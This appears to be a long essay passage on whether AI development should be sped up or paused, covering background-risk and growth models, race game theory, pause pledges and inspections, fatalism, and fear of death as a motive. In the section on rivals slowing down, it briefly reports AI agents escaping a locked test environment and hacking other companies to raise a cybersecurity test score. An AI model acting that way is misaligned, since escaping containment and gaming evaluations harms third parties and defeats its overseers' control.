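Even 0.2% may be too high for the background risk, because only events that kill everyone count. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would not. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, cite an estimate that the risk of extinction from natural causes is less than one in 870,000 a year, so nearly all of the 0.2% would have to come from human activity. AI might increase that part before reducing it, for example by helping people design pathogens. Speed also helps less if superintelligence removes only some of the background risk. If it removed half, the background risk needed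 in the example would double to about 2.5% a year.

Other assumptions can still favor speed. In an early blog post, the charity evaluator GiveWell applied a simple model to a survey of participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophes. On that reading of the survey, faster AI could easily reduce humanity's total exposure to the most extreme risks, though GiveWell noted that the answer was highly sensitive to quantities that are very hard to estimate.

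### Growth and the "time of perils"

Economists have made this argument about technology as a whole. Aschenbrenner (2020), in *Existential risk and growth*, suggests that humanity may be living through a "time of perils", in which it is advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend much on safety. As people grow richer, an extra purchase adds less to their well-being and staying alive becomes more valuable by comparison, so they devote more of their resources to preventing disasters. The yearly risk therefore rises at first and later falls. Faster growth brings the dangerous years sooner but also gets humanity through them sooner.

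In a draft of the paper, however, Aschenbrenner (2019) found that catastrophe may be unavoidable if a growing economy creates danger much faster than safety spending can remove it.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simpler model, the yearly risk depends only on the level of technology. The total risk is the yearly risk at each level multiplied by the time spent there, added up over all levels. Faster progress reduces the time spent at each level and so lowers the total, even if the yearly risk rises for a while. But if the yearly risk never falls toward zero, catastrophe is certain at any speed. Their full model also includes safety policy. In one example, with a yearly risk of 0.1% today and a 65% chance of long-term survival, jumping ahead by ten years of technological progress raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points.

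This is a small gain compared with the risks that concern people with a high p(doom). If hurrying added a one-off risk of just 1.1%, it would cancel the benefit of the ten-year jump. The combined view therefore depends mainly on how speed affects the transition risk, an effect Trammell and Aschenbrenner call ambiguous. Hurrying only changes the date of the danger if every new technology carries a fixed risk, but it can add to the danger if new technologies are riskier when they arrive close together. Good policy may offset this, because some precautions cover many experiments at once, such as monitoring a city's wastewater for new diseases.

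They also describe a case in which safety measures improve with time, however fast the dangerous technology advances. Faster progress then reduces the chance of long-term survival to zero. AI could be like this if more money and chips speed up capabilities while alignment research still takes years of human thought.

Their favorable results also concern speeding up all technologies together, with governments regulating them well, rather than speeding up AI alone. Greater wealth may change priorities too slowly to help with AI, since incomes that grow by 2% a year take 35 years to double. According to a forum summary, the philosopher David Thorstad's *High Risk, Low Reward* makes the more basic objection that the 2020 model treats consumption as the source of the danger, when the most worrying risks plausibly come from new technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their later model avoids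 this problem.

In a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimizes risk is typically above zero and may well be high. This is a good argument against permanent stagnation in a world that already has dangerous technologies. But exceeding that rate would also raise the risk, and the result doesn't show that AI is developing too slowly.

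Some readers have drawn conclusions that go beyond this research. The *Faster, Please!* newsletter article *AI acceleration* presents acceleration as the solution to AI risk and compares faster progress to traveling quickly through a dangerous area. 2PM's business newsletter *Strategy* (2026) concludes from the paper that "Once danger exists, time becomes the most expensive variable in the system." That is true of background risk, but not necessarily of a superintelligence that nobody has built yet, because extra time may make its launch safer.

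Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that supporting vaccines while discouraging work that makes pathogens easier to engineer may reduce pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research. Such measures would also weaken the case for hurrying AI, because waiting is safer when the background risk is lower.

### Safety research that needs advanced systems

Amodei's doubts about a pause in 2023 and the "safety windfall" in Bostrom's phased timing model both rest on the idea that safety researchers learn most from advanced systems. If so, moving quickly through the early stages loses little safety work and lets researchers reach the most productive period sooner.

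But speed alone doesn't give researchers more time with these systems. Suppose that at the present pace, two years would pass between the first AI that greatly helps alignment research and the first that could escape human control. At twice that pace, researchers would reach this period sooner, but it would last only one year. They benefit from arriving early only if developers then slow down. The argument therefore supports pausing late in development rather than early, and it supports acceleration before the pause only for someone who expects the pause to happen.

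Gyges, in *Against Doom & Pause AI*, gives a different reason to prefer the present course. The most advanced AI now needs so much electricity and so many chips that perhaps five companies do frontier research, which leaves only a few places to worry about. Gyges rejects the claim that doom is nearly certain, but argues that people who fear a sudden intelligence explosion in somebody's basement should hope that AI keeps needing this much power.

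Gyges concedes that future algorithms might be much more efficient. Bostrom worries that a pause might last until people could run dangerous systems on ordinary consumer hardware, when nobody could control them. But a faster race would probably also bring efficient algorithms sooner. The small number of companies building AI is at least as good a reason to regulate it now as to race, because governments can still find them all.

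### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm beyond delaying the benefits of AI, including the overhang and the longer exposure to other dangers. The table covers most of the others. Its last column, which is not from Bostrom, gives a response to each problem that would not require faster development.

| What goes wrong | Why it could do harm | Response short of speeding up |
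|---|---|---|
| The pause comes too early | People think it was pointless and refuse a later one | Pause later |
| Governments write poor rules | Paperwork displaces work on the real dangers | Write narrower rules |
| Development moves elsewhere | Secret programs or less careful countries take over | Include more countries, with inspections |
| The military is exempt | AI becomes more destructive, with less public oversight | Allow no exemption |
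| Enforcement requires strict control | Governments become more totalitarian | Limit the scope and length of the pause |
| The pause never ends | Humanity never gets the benefits | Set an end date |
| People ignore the warnings and nothing happens | They also ignore later warnings | Make more careful predictions |
| The campaign causes a backlash | AI companies close ranks and push safety researchers aside | Campaign for measures with wider support |
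| The economy falls into recession | People fight over limited resources | Keep useful applications running |

Some of these responses conflict. Inspections strict enough to stop cheating bring the world closer to the control apparatus that Bostrom fears, and an end date can encourage developers to stockpile chips. Critics of a long ban argue that as algorithms improve, enforcing it might eventually require policing personal computers. Governments restrict nuclear materials without running police states, but software is harder to control because it is so easy to copy.

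Bostrom calls these dangers numerous and quite plausible, but he doesn't estimate how likely they are. Their likelihood matters because a pause that might backfire can still lower the overall risk. Suppose p(doom) is 50% at the present pace, 35% if a pause works and 60% if it backfires. The pause then lowers the risk only if its chance of backfiring is below 60%. Someone who thinks the chance is higher should oppose this pause, but would need a separate argument for going faster than the present pace.

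Campaigning for a pause could have effects even if no pause ever began. Gyges worries that calls for a ban drown out better measures, such as safety evaluations and research into how AI systems work internally. Gyges also quotes the policy writer Leicht, who thinks campaigns for a pause will probably fail and leave a much worse political environment behind. Bostrom sees possible benefits too, since even a failed campaign might lead governments to fund safety research as a more acceptable alternative.

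Of the outcomes on the list, a permanent ban most clearly threatens humanity's long-term future. Humanity eventually dies out under any constant background risk, so in Binder's model it is always better to launch at some point than never, however dangerous the system. But it can still be best to wait decades before launching, as in the example above.

The severity of the other problems depends on who pauses. Bostrom distinguishes three cases and finds one relatively attractive, in which the leading developer uses up some of its lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new regulator, and it is unlikely to become permanent because it ends when a competitor catches up. It is also likely to be short. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models AI pauses, assumes that a competitor starting six months behind would take about 12 months to overtake a leader that has stopped.

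A government moratorium could last longer, but it increases the danger of bureaucracy, military control and misuse of power. Bostrom thinks a moratorium is less likely to become permanent if officials adopt it for practical reasons than if it grows out of a mass movement against AI. Allowing developers to release AGI once it meets government safety standards might be better in theory, but he doubts that anyone could define the standards precisely enough.

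An international prohibition with effective inspections could avoid military exemptions. It is also the kind of ban most likely to become permanent, because development could not continue anywhere else. Without tight enforcement, AI would advance only in secret programs or in the least cooperative countries. Bostrom suggests a more limited agreement for a time when American and Chinese projects are nearly tied and about to build dangerous systems. Both would suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors checking that their biggest AI centers were idle. A person who takes Bostrom's whole list seriously could support that agreement while opposing both an early ban and a faster race.

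## Inevitability, rivalry and fatalism

The arguments so far assume that people can choose between a fast and a slow course. Many people who work on AI doubt that they have this choice, and they give reasons that are easy to confuse:

- Someone will build advanced AI whatever I do.
- My rivals will not stop if I do.
- Doom will come whatever anyone does.

A person can hold any one of these beliefs without the others. An engineer may think her company would replace her if she quit, yet expect governments to slow the whole industry. A president may be sure a rival country won't stop alone but think it would sign a treaty. Someone who considers advanced AI inevitable may expect it to go well.

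### "Someone else will build it"

The counterfactual effect of an action is the difference between what happens if someone takes it and what would happen otherwise. If an engineer leaves an AI company and an equally good one takes her place the next day, her departure has almost no effect on when AGI arrives. The inevitability claim extends this reasoning to companies and countries. On this view, advanced AI will arrive whether or not any one of them helps to build it.

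If the claim is true, it answers one objection to taking part. An engineer who would change nothing by leaving does not make a catastrophe more likely by staying. She might stay for the salary, or because she would be more careful than her replacement. Anthropic's "calculated bet" that safety-focused developers should be at the frontier applies the same reasoning to a company.

Believing that advanced AI is inevitable gives a person no reason to want it sooner. If she cannot affect the date, pushing for speed achieves nothing. More often a person has a small influence, which reduces the benefits and harms of speed in the same proportion. Suppose safety research lowers the risk of extinction at launch by two percentage points a year. Delaying the launch by a day then prevents about 450,000 expected deaths, while about 170,000 people die of other causes that day. Delaying it by a minute prevents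 about 310 expected deaths, while about 120 people die. Counting deaths alone, delay is better by the same ratio in both cases. If safety research were slow enough to make hurrying better, hurrying would be better for everyone, however small their influence.

People can also delay things they cannot prevent. People who accept that they will die eventually still look both ways before crossing the street. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (Martin, 2026), Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations describes a "collective fatalism in the industry", the belief that if a technology is possible, someone will eventually invent it. That is an inevitability claim, since it leaves open when the technology will arrive and how safe it will be. Martin thinks people who accept it will find an indefinite pause impractical, but may still hope to slow AI enough to get safeguards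 in place first.

Joining the race can also change how others behave. Suppose a careless company would build superintelligence with a 30% risk of extinction. If a more careful company, whose system would carry a 20% risk, entered the race with an even chance of finishing first, the overall risk would fall to 25%. But if the added competition made both companies hurry, raising the risk of each system by five percentage points, the overall risk would return to 30%.

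A company might also leave a race that will go on without it. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, which Joe Carlsmith of Anthropic wrote in a personal capacity, lists several possible reasons. The company might refuse to destroy humanity even if someone else will do it anyway, hope to reduce the pressure on others, or want to act as it wishes everyone in its position would. It could go on publishing safety research, although it would fall behind the most advanced systems.

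### Technologies that people have held back

History does not support the idea that people always build whatever they can. Biologists cloned a sheep in 1996, but nobody has credibly reported the birth of a cloned human. Nearly all countries have joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and its members have destroyed the stockpiles they declared, though Syria kept using chemical weapons after it joined.

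A more recent case is mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things. Researchers who had pioneered work on such organisms agreed to halt it because they could not rule out a catastrophe. The forum proposal *Could frontier AI researchers collectively slow the race* takes their decision as a model for AI.

These cases show that restraint is possible, but they are weak evidence that it will happen with AI. Nobody was earning billions of dollars from mirror life, and cloning a person would not help a country win a war. Chemical weapons had military uses, but armies had other weapons that often worked better. Advanced AI could bring both profit and power, but it also depends on enormous computing power from a very specific supply chain, which Carlsmith considers an important source of leverage for anyone trying to restrain it.

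Expecting rivals to race can also become a self-fulfilling prophecy, as Carlsmith warns. If there are five leading companies, each may be right that the other four would continue without it, but AI might still arrive later if all five stopped. If each company treats the others' behavior as fixed, none of them will try to arrange a joint halt.

Events in 2026 give some reason to think that rivals might consider slowing down. In July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident forced the company to pause its model training. Martin reports that when Amodei called for slower progress in September, the leaders of OpenAI,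 Google and xAI agreed within a day.

But agreeing in public is much easier than slowing down. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public, and AI stocks fell after the leaders' remarks. OpenAI's pause followed an emergency, so it is not good evidence that a company would give up months of progress because of a danger that had not yet appeared.

### How a race wears down safety

In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) show how competition can make developers careless even when they all understand the danger. In their model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

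Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. If e is 0, teams don't care who wins, and if e is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount ε (epsilon), its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, so it gains εse/μ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the reduction makes a disaster more likely by ε, for an expected loss of ε/n. Teams have no reason to change their safety level once the gain equals the loss, which happens when

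s = μ/(en),

or at total safety if μ is at least en. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which nobody can benefit by changing only their own. The teams might reach it gradually, as each one drops a few precautions in response to the others.

The table applies the model's formulas with μ set to 1, which makes the best possible team's lead over the worst equal to what a team could gain by dropping all its precautions.

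| Teams | Enmity (e) | Risk if no team knows any capabilities | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Greater enmity makes each of these races more dangerous, and so do additional teams. However, extra teams can make the race safer if capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took risks to catch up. Knowledge of capabilities also increases the danger, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has less room for precautions.

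Two hostile teams that know nothing about capabilities would both benefit from an agreement to take full precautions. In equilibrium, each has an even chance of winning with an AI that works half the time, so its expected payoff is 0.25. With full precautions, each would still have an even chance of winning, but the AI would always work, so the expected payoff would be 0.5. Without an agreement, either team could then do better by cutting a few precautions, and the race would start again.

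The model helps explain why people who fear a disaster might contribute to it. But the race leaves both teams worse off, so the model gives them no reason to welcome it. The model also leaves out when AI arrives and the possibility of stopping, both of which matter to the combined view.

### When racing is the best reply

Suppose two countries, A and B, must each choose whether to race toward superintelligence or go slowly. The table shows how likely A's leaders think human extinction is in each case. The numbers are illustrative, but Carlsmith uses similar ones.

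| | B goes slowly | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes slowly** | 10% | 50% |
| **A races** | 40% | 45% |

Country A's leaders think their engineers are more careful than country B's, so they would rather race than let B race alone. B's leaders reason the same way about A.

If A cares only about avoiding extinction, its best choice depends on B. If B races, A should race too, because this lowers the risk from 50% to 45%. If B goes slowly, A should too, because racing would raise the risk from 10% to 40%. The situation therefore has two stable outcomes, and both countries prefer the one in which they go slowly.

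Carlsmith compares this to a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. Each will hunt the stag if he trusts the other to do the same. If q is the probability that B goes slowly, A's risk is 50 − 40q percent if A goes slowly and 45 − 5q percent if A races. A doesn't need much trust in B, since going slowly is better whenever q is above about 14%.

Leaders who race for this reason can coherently have a p(doom) of 45% while still pushing their own country's AI forward. But they don't want the world to reach superintelligence sooner, and they should welcome a reliable agreement to slow down. If they would reject one, they must also have another reason for racing.

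One such reason is the prize for winning. In the next table, a future that neither country dominates has a value of 1. Winning is worth more to A, and losing is worth less. If both countries race, each is equally likely to win, so the average value of survival remains 1.

| Value to A if it wins | Value to A if B wins | A should go slowly if the chance that B does is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 14% |
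| 1.2 | 0.8 | 45% |
| 1.4 | 0.6 | 81% |
| 1.6 | 0.4 | No chance is high enough |

At a value of 1.6, if B holds back, A gets 60% × 1.6, or 0.96, by racing and 0.90 by holding back too. If B races, A gets 0.55 by racing and 50% × 0.4, or 0.20, by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does. The same is true of B, so both race and get 0.55 instead of 0.90. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leads to a result that both consider worse than mutual restraint.

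The change occurs when winning becomes worth more than 1.5 times as much as a shared future. The fast-versus-slow inequality gives the same figure, because racing alone raises the risk from 10% to 40%. Noosphere89, a commenter on Katja Grace's essay, adds that people who expect AI to be extremely powerful have more reason to care which side gets it. Expecting AI to be that powerful can therefore make both the danger and the prize seem larger.

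Small changes in the forecasts matter too. If a race between the two countries carried a 55% risk instead of 45%, perhaps because either country's system could escape control, and A cared only about survival, A would do better to go slowly even if B raced. Carlsmith also considers a rival that does not believe in the danger at all, and so would race whatever A did and would not want an agreement to slow down. A might then have to convince it of the danger before negotiations could succeed.

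If the rival races, the case for A racing too depends on A being right that its participation lowers the risk. In the example, the reduction is only five percentage points, and people who want to win have an obvious motive to overestimate how careful they are.

### What pledges and inspections would change

In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warn that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then advance faster than people can understand or control it. They also say that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow everyone together. They ask the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop these "technical and governance tools", but they do not specify the tools or ask anyone to slow down immediately.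 They want the tools in case slowing down ever becomes necessary, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

The statement could help even before any tools exist. John Schulman, a signer and the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that it helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be needed. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Common knowledge could be almost enough in a stag hunt, because each side will go slowly once it is confident that the other will. Such confidence doesn't help in a prisoner's dilemma, where racing is better for each country even if its rival is certain to go slowly.

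Even imperfect inspections can remove this temptation. Suppose A and B have agreed to go slowly, and winning is worth 1.6. Keeping the agreement is worth 0.90 to A, and cheating successfully is worth 0.96. But if B discovers the cheating in time to join the race, A gets only 0.55. Cheating is no longer worthwhile if the chance of timely discovery is above about 15%. If winning were worth 2 and losing were worth nothing, the chance would have to be above 46%.

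Timely discovery may be hard because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can detect a better algorithm. In the race model, inspections could increase the danger if they revealed how close the teams were without limiting what the teams did next.

A conditional pledge deals with the fear of stopping alone. *Could frontier AI researchers collectively slow the race* proposes that researchers promise to stop improving AI capabilities for a set number of months if enough of their peers at all the leading companies promise the same. A website would publish the number of pledges at each company without naming the companies. Signing would carry less risk than resigning alone because nobody would have to stop until enough others had signed. Even if the pledge never took effect, the numbers would show how many researchers were willing to make a personal sacrifice to slow the race.

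The sacrifice could be large. Researchers might lose their jobs, and foreigners on some American work visas would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor. Chinese researchers might face worse consequences. One commenter estimated that the companies he trusted least were only two to five months behind the leader, so a year-long pause would also need support from researchers at xAI. The pledge also would not prevent cheating, because a company whose competitors had all stopped would have a strong reason to restart work in secret, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

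Other commitments depend on what AI can do. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes promises by developers to have specific safeguards in place if a model gains a certain dangerous ability, and to delay the model if necessary. For example, a developer whose model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction would have to ensure that ordinary users couldn't easily get such help. A company that makes this promise may lose the race to one that doesn't.

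*Coordinated Pausing* tries to solve this problem by having several developers test their models and pause when they find dangerous capabilities. It describes four versions:

- Each developer pauses voluntarily, under pressure from the public.
- Developers agree in advance to pause together under certain conditions.
- A single auditor tests several developers' models, and all of them pause if any model fails.
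- The law requires developers to run the tests and to pause if they find dangerous capabilities.

The last two give each company more assurance that its competitors will stop too. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that national laws could provide this assurance among companies within one country, at least compared with international agreements. No world government exists to enforce a pause on every country, and he worries that creating such an authority would concentrate too much power.

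A country that is behind may be easier to persuade to slow down than one might expect. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* argues that a few weeks' delay could hurt leading Chinese companies less than their American competitors, especially if an agreement let them catch up. The post compares this to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union. The Soviets were slightly behind in some technology when the talks began, but preferred a small, fixed disadvantage to a race they might lose badly. The leader gives up some of its advantage when others catch up, so to agree it has to value the lower risk of catastrophe more.

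### The idle argument

Someone who thinks rivals will race whatever she does can still believe the outcome depends on what they all do together. A fatalist denies even this. In *Fatalism*, Craig (1998) describes one form of fatalism as the view that human choices and actions have no influence on future events. He calls this view "barely coherent" on its face and suggests that it may simply express resignation.

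In *On Fate*, Cicero presents an argument for giving up, using the example of a sick man. If the man is fated to recover, he will recover whether or not he calls a doctor, and if he is fated not to recover, he won't in either case. One or the other is fated, so calling a doctor is pointless. Ancient philosophers called this the idle argument, because anyone who accepted it would never do anything.

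The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus, who believed in fate, answered that fate can include the means as well as the result. If Laius is fated to have a son, it makes no sense to add that he will have one whether or not he sleeps with a woman. Likewise, a wrestler cannot be fated to wrestle at Olympia whether or not he has an opponent. The sick man may be fated both to call the doctor and to recover as a result.

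The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on fatalism accepts this reply but says it leaves some questions about fate and deliberation open, because it shows only that the idle argument doesn't show that deliberation is pointless. Some versions of the argument don't involve fate, and the entry says it is unclear exactly where they go wrong.

Dummett (1964), in *Bringing About the Past*, tries to find the mistake in a version of the fatalist argument that was popular in London during the wartime bombing. Either a bomb will kill you or it won't. If it will, your precautions will fail, and if it won't, you don't need them, so there is no point in going to a shelter.

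Suppose a woman takes shelter during an air raid and survives. In a weak sense of "if", it is true that she will survive if she doesn't take shelter, because she is going to survive. In the same sense, it is also true that she will die if she doesn't take shelter, because such statements count as true whenever their condition is false, and she does take shelter. Dummett points out that the two statements are compatible, so the first does not show that the shelter was useless, and it may have saved her life.

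The AI version of the argument is that either AI will kill everyone or it won't, so caution is either useless or unnecessary, and humanity may as well hurry. This has the same flaw, because humanity might survive only if developers are careful. If the argument did work, it would also make hurrying pointless, since humanity either will reach utopia or won't.

### When doom would be a reason to hurry

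To get from "we are doomed" to "we should speed up", a person has to believe that nobody's actions can change the risk but that speed can still bring some benefit.

Even a fixed probability of doom does not always favor speed. If superintelligence is certain to kill everyone whenever it arrives, each year of delay gives billions of people another year of life, so a complete pessimist has a strong reason to delay it. In Bostrom's now-or-never model, a fixed risk favors launching immediately only if it is below 97%. At 99%, launching immediately gives people an expected 14 years of life, compared with 40 if nobody ever launches.

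The conclusion would be different if the date of the catastrophe were also fixed. Someone convinced that a rival's AI will kill everyone in ten years, whatever anyone does, might want better medicine and more enjoyable lives until then. That would be a reason to develop useful applications quickly, but it would justify hurrying toward superintelligence only if doing so could not make the catastrophe come sooner.

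Even a very high risk of doom can also be reduced. If a precaution lowered the risk of extinction from 99% to 98%, humanity would still probably die out, but its chance of survival would double. The precaution would prevent about 82 million expected deaths, as many as a reduction from 50% to 49%. A pessimist can treat the risk as fixed only by believing both that no amount of research would make superintelligence safe and that nobody can stop its development. Someone who thinks research can't make it safe but that its development can be stopped has a strong reason to support a ban.

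### "Death with Dignity"

Eliezer Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity" post shows how pessimistic a person can be without becoming a fatalist. He published it on April Fools' Day in 2022 as the supposed new strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the research organization he co-founded. The strategy was partly a joke, but he seriously thought humanity would almost certainly fail to solve alignment. He wrote that the chance of survival was so low that doubling it would take it "from 0% to 0%".

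Yudkowsky expected that if the most careful companies held back, another would destroy the world perhaps a year later, but he still thought it better for them to hold back. He suggested that people who had lost hope of survival should aim to help humanity die with more dignity, which he measured by the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival.

If p is the chance of survival, the odds are p/(1 − p). Doubling the odds adds one bit to the log odds, whatever the starting point. Raising the chance of survival from 1% to 2% adds about one bit, and so does raising it from 50% to 67%. Measuring progress this way lets people see their work as worthwhile even when success is very unlikely. For someone with a single estimate of the risk, anything that increases the log odds also makes survival more likely, so going faster counts as progress only if it makes AI safer.

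The measure works less well for choosing between projects that would help in different circumstances. Gaining one bit when the chance of survival is 1% prevents about 80 million expected deaths, while gaining one bit when the chance is 50% prevents about 1.4 billion. A person who isn't sure how bad the situation is and wants to save as many lives as possible should therefore give more attention to the hopeful possibilities than they would if they were maximizing log odds.

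Yudkowsky denied that dying with dignity meant giving up, since giving up would not improve the odds. He admitted that he had exhausted himself and was now trying less hard, but said that anyone who fought a little longer would die with a little more dignity. He also opposed desperate schemes, in which people propose acting as if an unlikely plan will work because everyone is dead if it doesn't. He thought this led them to make one comforting assumption after another until their plans had little to do with reality.

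Some readers accepted his forecast but disliked his advice. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* calls the phrase depressing and says it would make people less effective. A card player's outs are the cards that could still turn a losing hand into a winning one. Playing to them means concentrating on the situations in which one can still win.

An accelerationist might use the same idea to argue for hurrying, but the argument leaves out the cases between very hard and easy alignment. The argument is that if alignment is very hard, everyone will die anyway, so people should plan for the case in which it is easy, and then they may as well hurry. Suppose instead there is an 85% chance that humanity dies whatever it does, a 5% chance that it survives whatever it does, and a 10% chance that it survives only if it goes slowly. The first two possibilities don't affect whether speed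 is safer, so the decision depends on the third. Going slowly triples the chance of survival, from 5% to 15%, even though extinction is still by far the most likely result.

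## Fear of death as a motive for speed

Bostrom's models assume that people want to go on living. Some supporters of speed say they favor it for this reason, because they expect to die of old age unless superintelligence arrives in time to prevent it. They may have weighed the danger of dying before AGI against the danger of dying because of it and decided that speed is worth the risk. But fear of death may also make the arguments for speed seem stronger than they are, without people noticing its influence.

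### People who say they would take the gamble

One forum writer wanted developers to balance caution and recklessness so that AGI arrives at the last possible moment that still saves the writer and the people close to them. Waiting until then would leave as much time for safety work as their survival allows, so this is not a wish for the greatest possible speed.

The writer had never met anyone else who said this, and people they told in person reacted with suspicion or hostility. The writer wondered whether many supporters of acceleration secretly feel the same way, but noted that those supporters mostly post anonymously, so they could admit it with little risk.

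Several readers admitted to this motive. One had no interest in a glorious future without themselves or anyone they loved, and did not mind if others called them a sociopath. Another said the worst day for a superintelligence to arrive would be a week after their own death, and the best would be a week before it. A third shared the wish but wanted AI development to stop, because they were almost certain that AGI would kill everyone if it came soon and were young enough to prefer the years a delay would bring.

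Other readers questioned whether fear of death was a good reason to hurry. One thought most decent people would give their lives to save their civilization from extinction. Another asked whether hurrying would help the people who wanted it, since most people in their 20s and 30s have only about a 10% chance of dying before AGI arrives at the current pace.

That estimate puts a tight limit on how much risk a young person should accept for their own sake. If there is a 50% chance that AGI kills everyone when it arrives, someone with a 10% chance of dying first has a 45% chance of living to see a good outcome (0.9 × 0.5). AGI arriving tomorrow would improve that chance only if the risk stayed below 55%. Someone with a 60% chance of dying first has only a 20% chance of seeing a good outcome, so AGI arriving tomorrow would improve their chance at any risk below 80%. A young person who wants to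 hurry is therefore more likely to be thinking of someone else. For example, one reader, a doctor, had a 95-year-old grandfather.

Readers also asked why people so afraid of dying don't rely on cryonics. Cryonics should be compared with the extra chance of survival that comes from developing AI faster. A supporter of speed might give cryonics a 10% chance of making him immortal and AI a 20% chance, but the 20% includes the chance that AI would save him even if it were developed more slowly. Faster development could add far less than ten percentage points. Cryonics also puts nobody else at risk. However, it is hard to persuade relatives to sign up, and a hostile AI could destroy frozen bodies too.

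People who see a large expected gain aren't always willing to gamble on it. Another forum writer thinks AI will more likely than not kill everyone within 20 years, but calculates that their own life expectancy is billions of years because AI might create a utopia instead. They imagine a button with a 60% chance of killing them and a 15% chance of sending them to that utopia. They would be very scared to press it, and they wish humanity were more careful.

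### Funding longevity research instead

If fear of aging makes people hurry, a cure for aging might make them more patient. One forum proposal recommends working on longevity for this reason. Its author thinks many people in AI feel they have nothing to lose, because aging will kill them anyway. If medicine could reverse aging before AGI arrived, they would be risking an indefinitely long life and would have a strong reason to be careful.

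Even a realistic prospect of treatment could have some of this effect, because it lowers the highest acceptable risk in the now-or-never model. A healthy 40-year-old who expected good treatments by age 70 could wait for safer AI even if no treatment existed yet.

The proposal assumes that curing aging is easier than solving alignment, and forum readers disagree about how close a cure is. The doctor was about 70% confident that, without AGI or a catastrophe, medicine would within 20 years reach "longevity escape velocity," the point at which life expectancy rises by at least a year every year. He put the risk from AGI at about 30% and did not fully support acceleration, because he expected it to shorten his life on balance. By contrast, the reader who had no interest in a future without their loved ones thought the chance of living much longer without AI's help was negligible. Both reached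 conclusions that were sensible given their forecasts.

The cure might also come too late, because many AI developers expect AGI in much less than 20 years and new treatments need long trials. A critic of the proposal raised the more basic objection that there is no evidence that the wish to defeat aging drives the AI race, and that humanity has never made anti-aging research a priority. The author admitted to speculating, and replied that evidence is hard to find because few people say openly that they want to live forever.

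As the critic's point implies, longevity research would do little to slow a company racing for profit or a government that fears a rival. But it would save lives if it succeeded, whether or not it changed anyone's mind about AI.

### Terror management theory

Terror management theory, a well-known theory in psychology, holds that fear of death influences people far more than they realize. According to the theory, people protect themselves from the terror of knowing they will die by holding on to a cultural worldview that gives life meaning. They also need to feel that they live up to its standards. Religion can promise literal immortality, while children, nations and lasting achievements offer a symbolic kind.

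The theory predicts that people reminded of death will defend their worldview more strongly. Mortality salience is the state of being reminded of one's own death. In a typical experiment, half the participants write about how they feel about their own death and what will happen to them when they die. The others write about something else, such as dental pain or watching television. After a short distraction, everyone judges a person who supports or offends their values.

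In *Evidence For Terror Management Theory* (1989), Rosenblatt, Greenberg and colleagues tested how thinking about death affected judges, who had to set a bond for a woman accused of prostitution. The researchers later wrote in Scientific American that judges in the control group set an average of $50, while those who had thought about their own death set $455. They also wrote that more than 300 studies in about 20 countries had since supported terror management theory.

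In a 2010 meta-analysis of the published experiments, Burke and colleagues found an average effect of about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large for social psychology. With an effect of that size, about 79% of people who had written about death would defend their worldview more strongly than the average person in the control group.

Later attempts to repeat the experiments have mostly been disappointing. *Many Labs 4*, by Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, describes a test in 21 American laboratories with more than 2,200 participants. Participants wrote about death or a control topic, then rated the writers of a pro-American and an anti-American essay. About half the laboratories designed their own version from the published article, and the rest followed a procedure that drew on advice from the original researchers. Neither group of laboratories found the effect.

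The final estimate was 0.07 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.17. With that estimate, the 79% figure falls to about 53%, and 50% would mean no effect.

Defenders of the theory objected that the research plan had required at least 40 participants in each condition. When they left out the smaller laboratories, they found a significant effect. In *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues then reanalyzed the data under 45 combinations of rules about whom to include, and most of the results counted against an effect.

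The timing may have mattered too. The laboratories collected their data between September 2016 and May 2017, around Donald Trump's election, and at least one of the original researchers had said they would not run the study then. But an effect that an election can hide is probably too fragile to explain much about how people judge AI.

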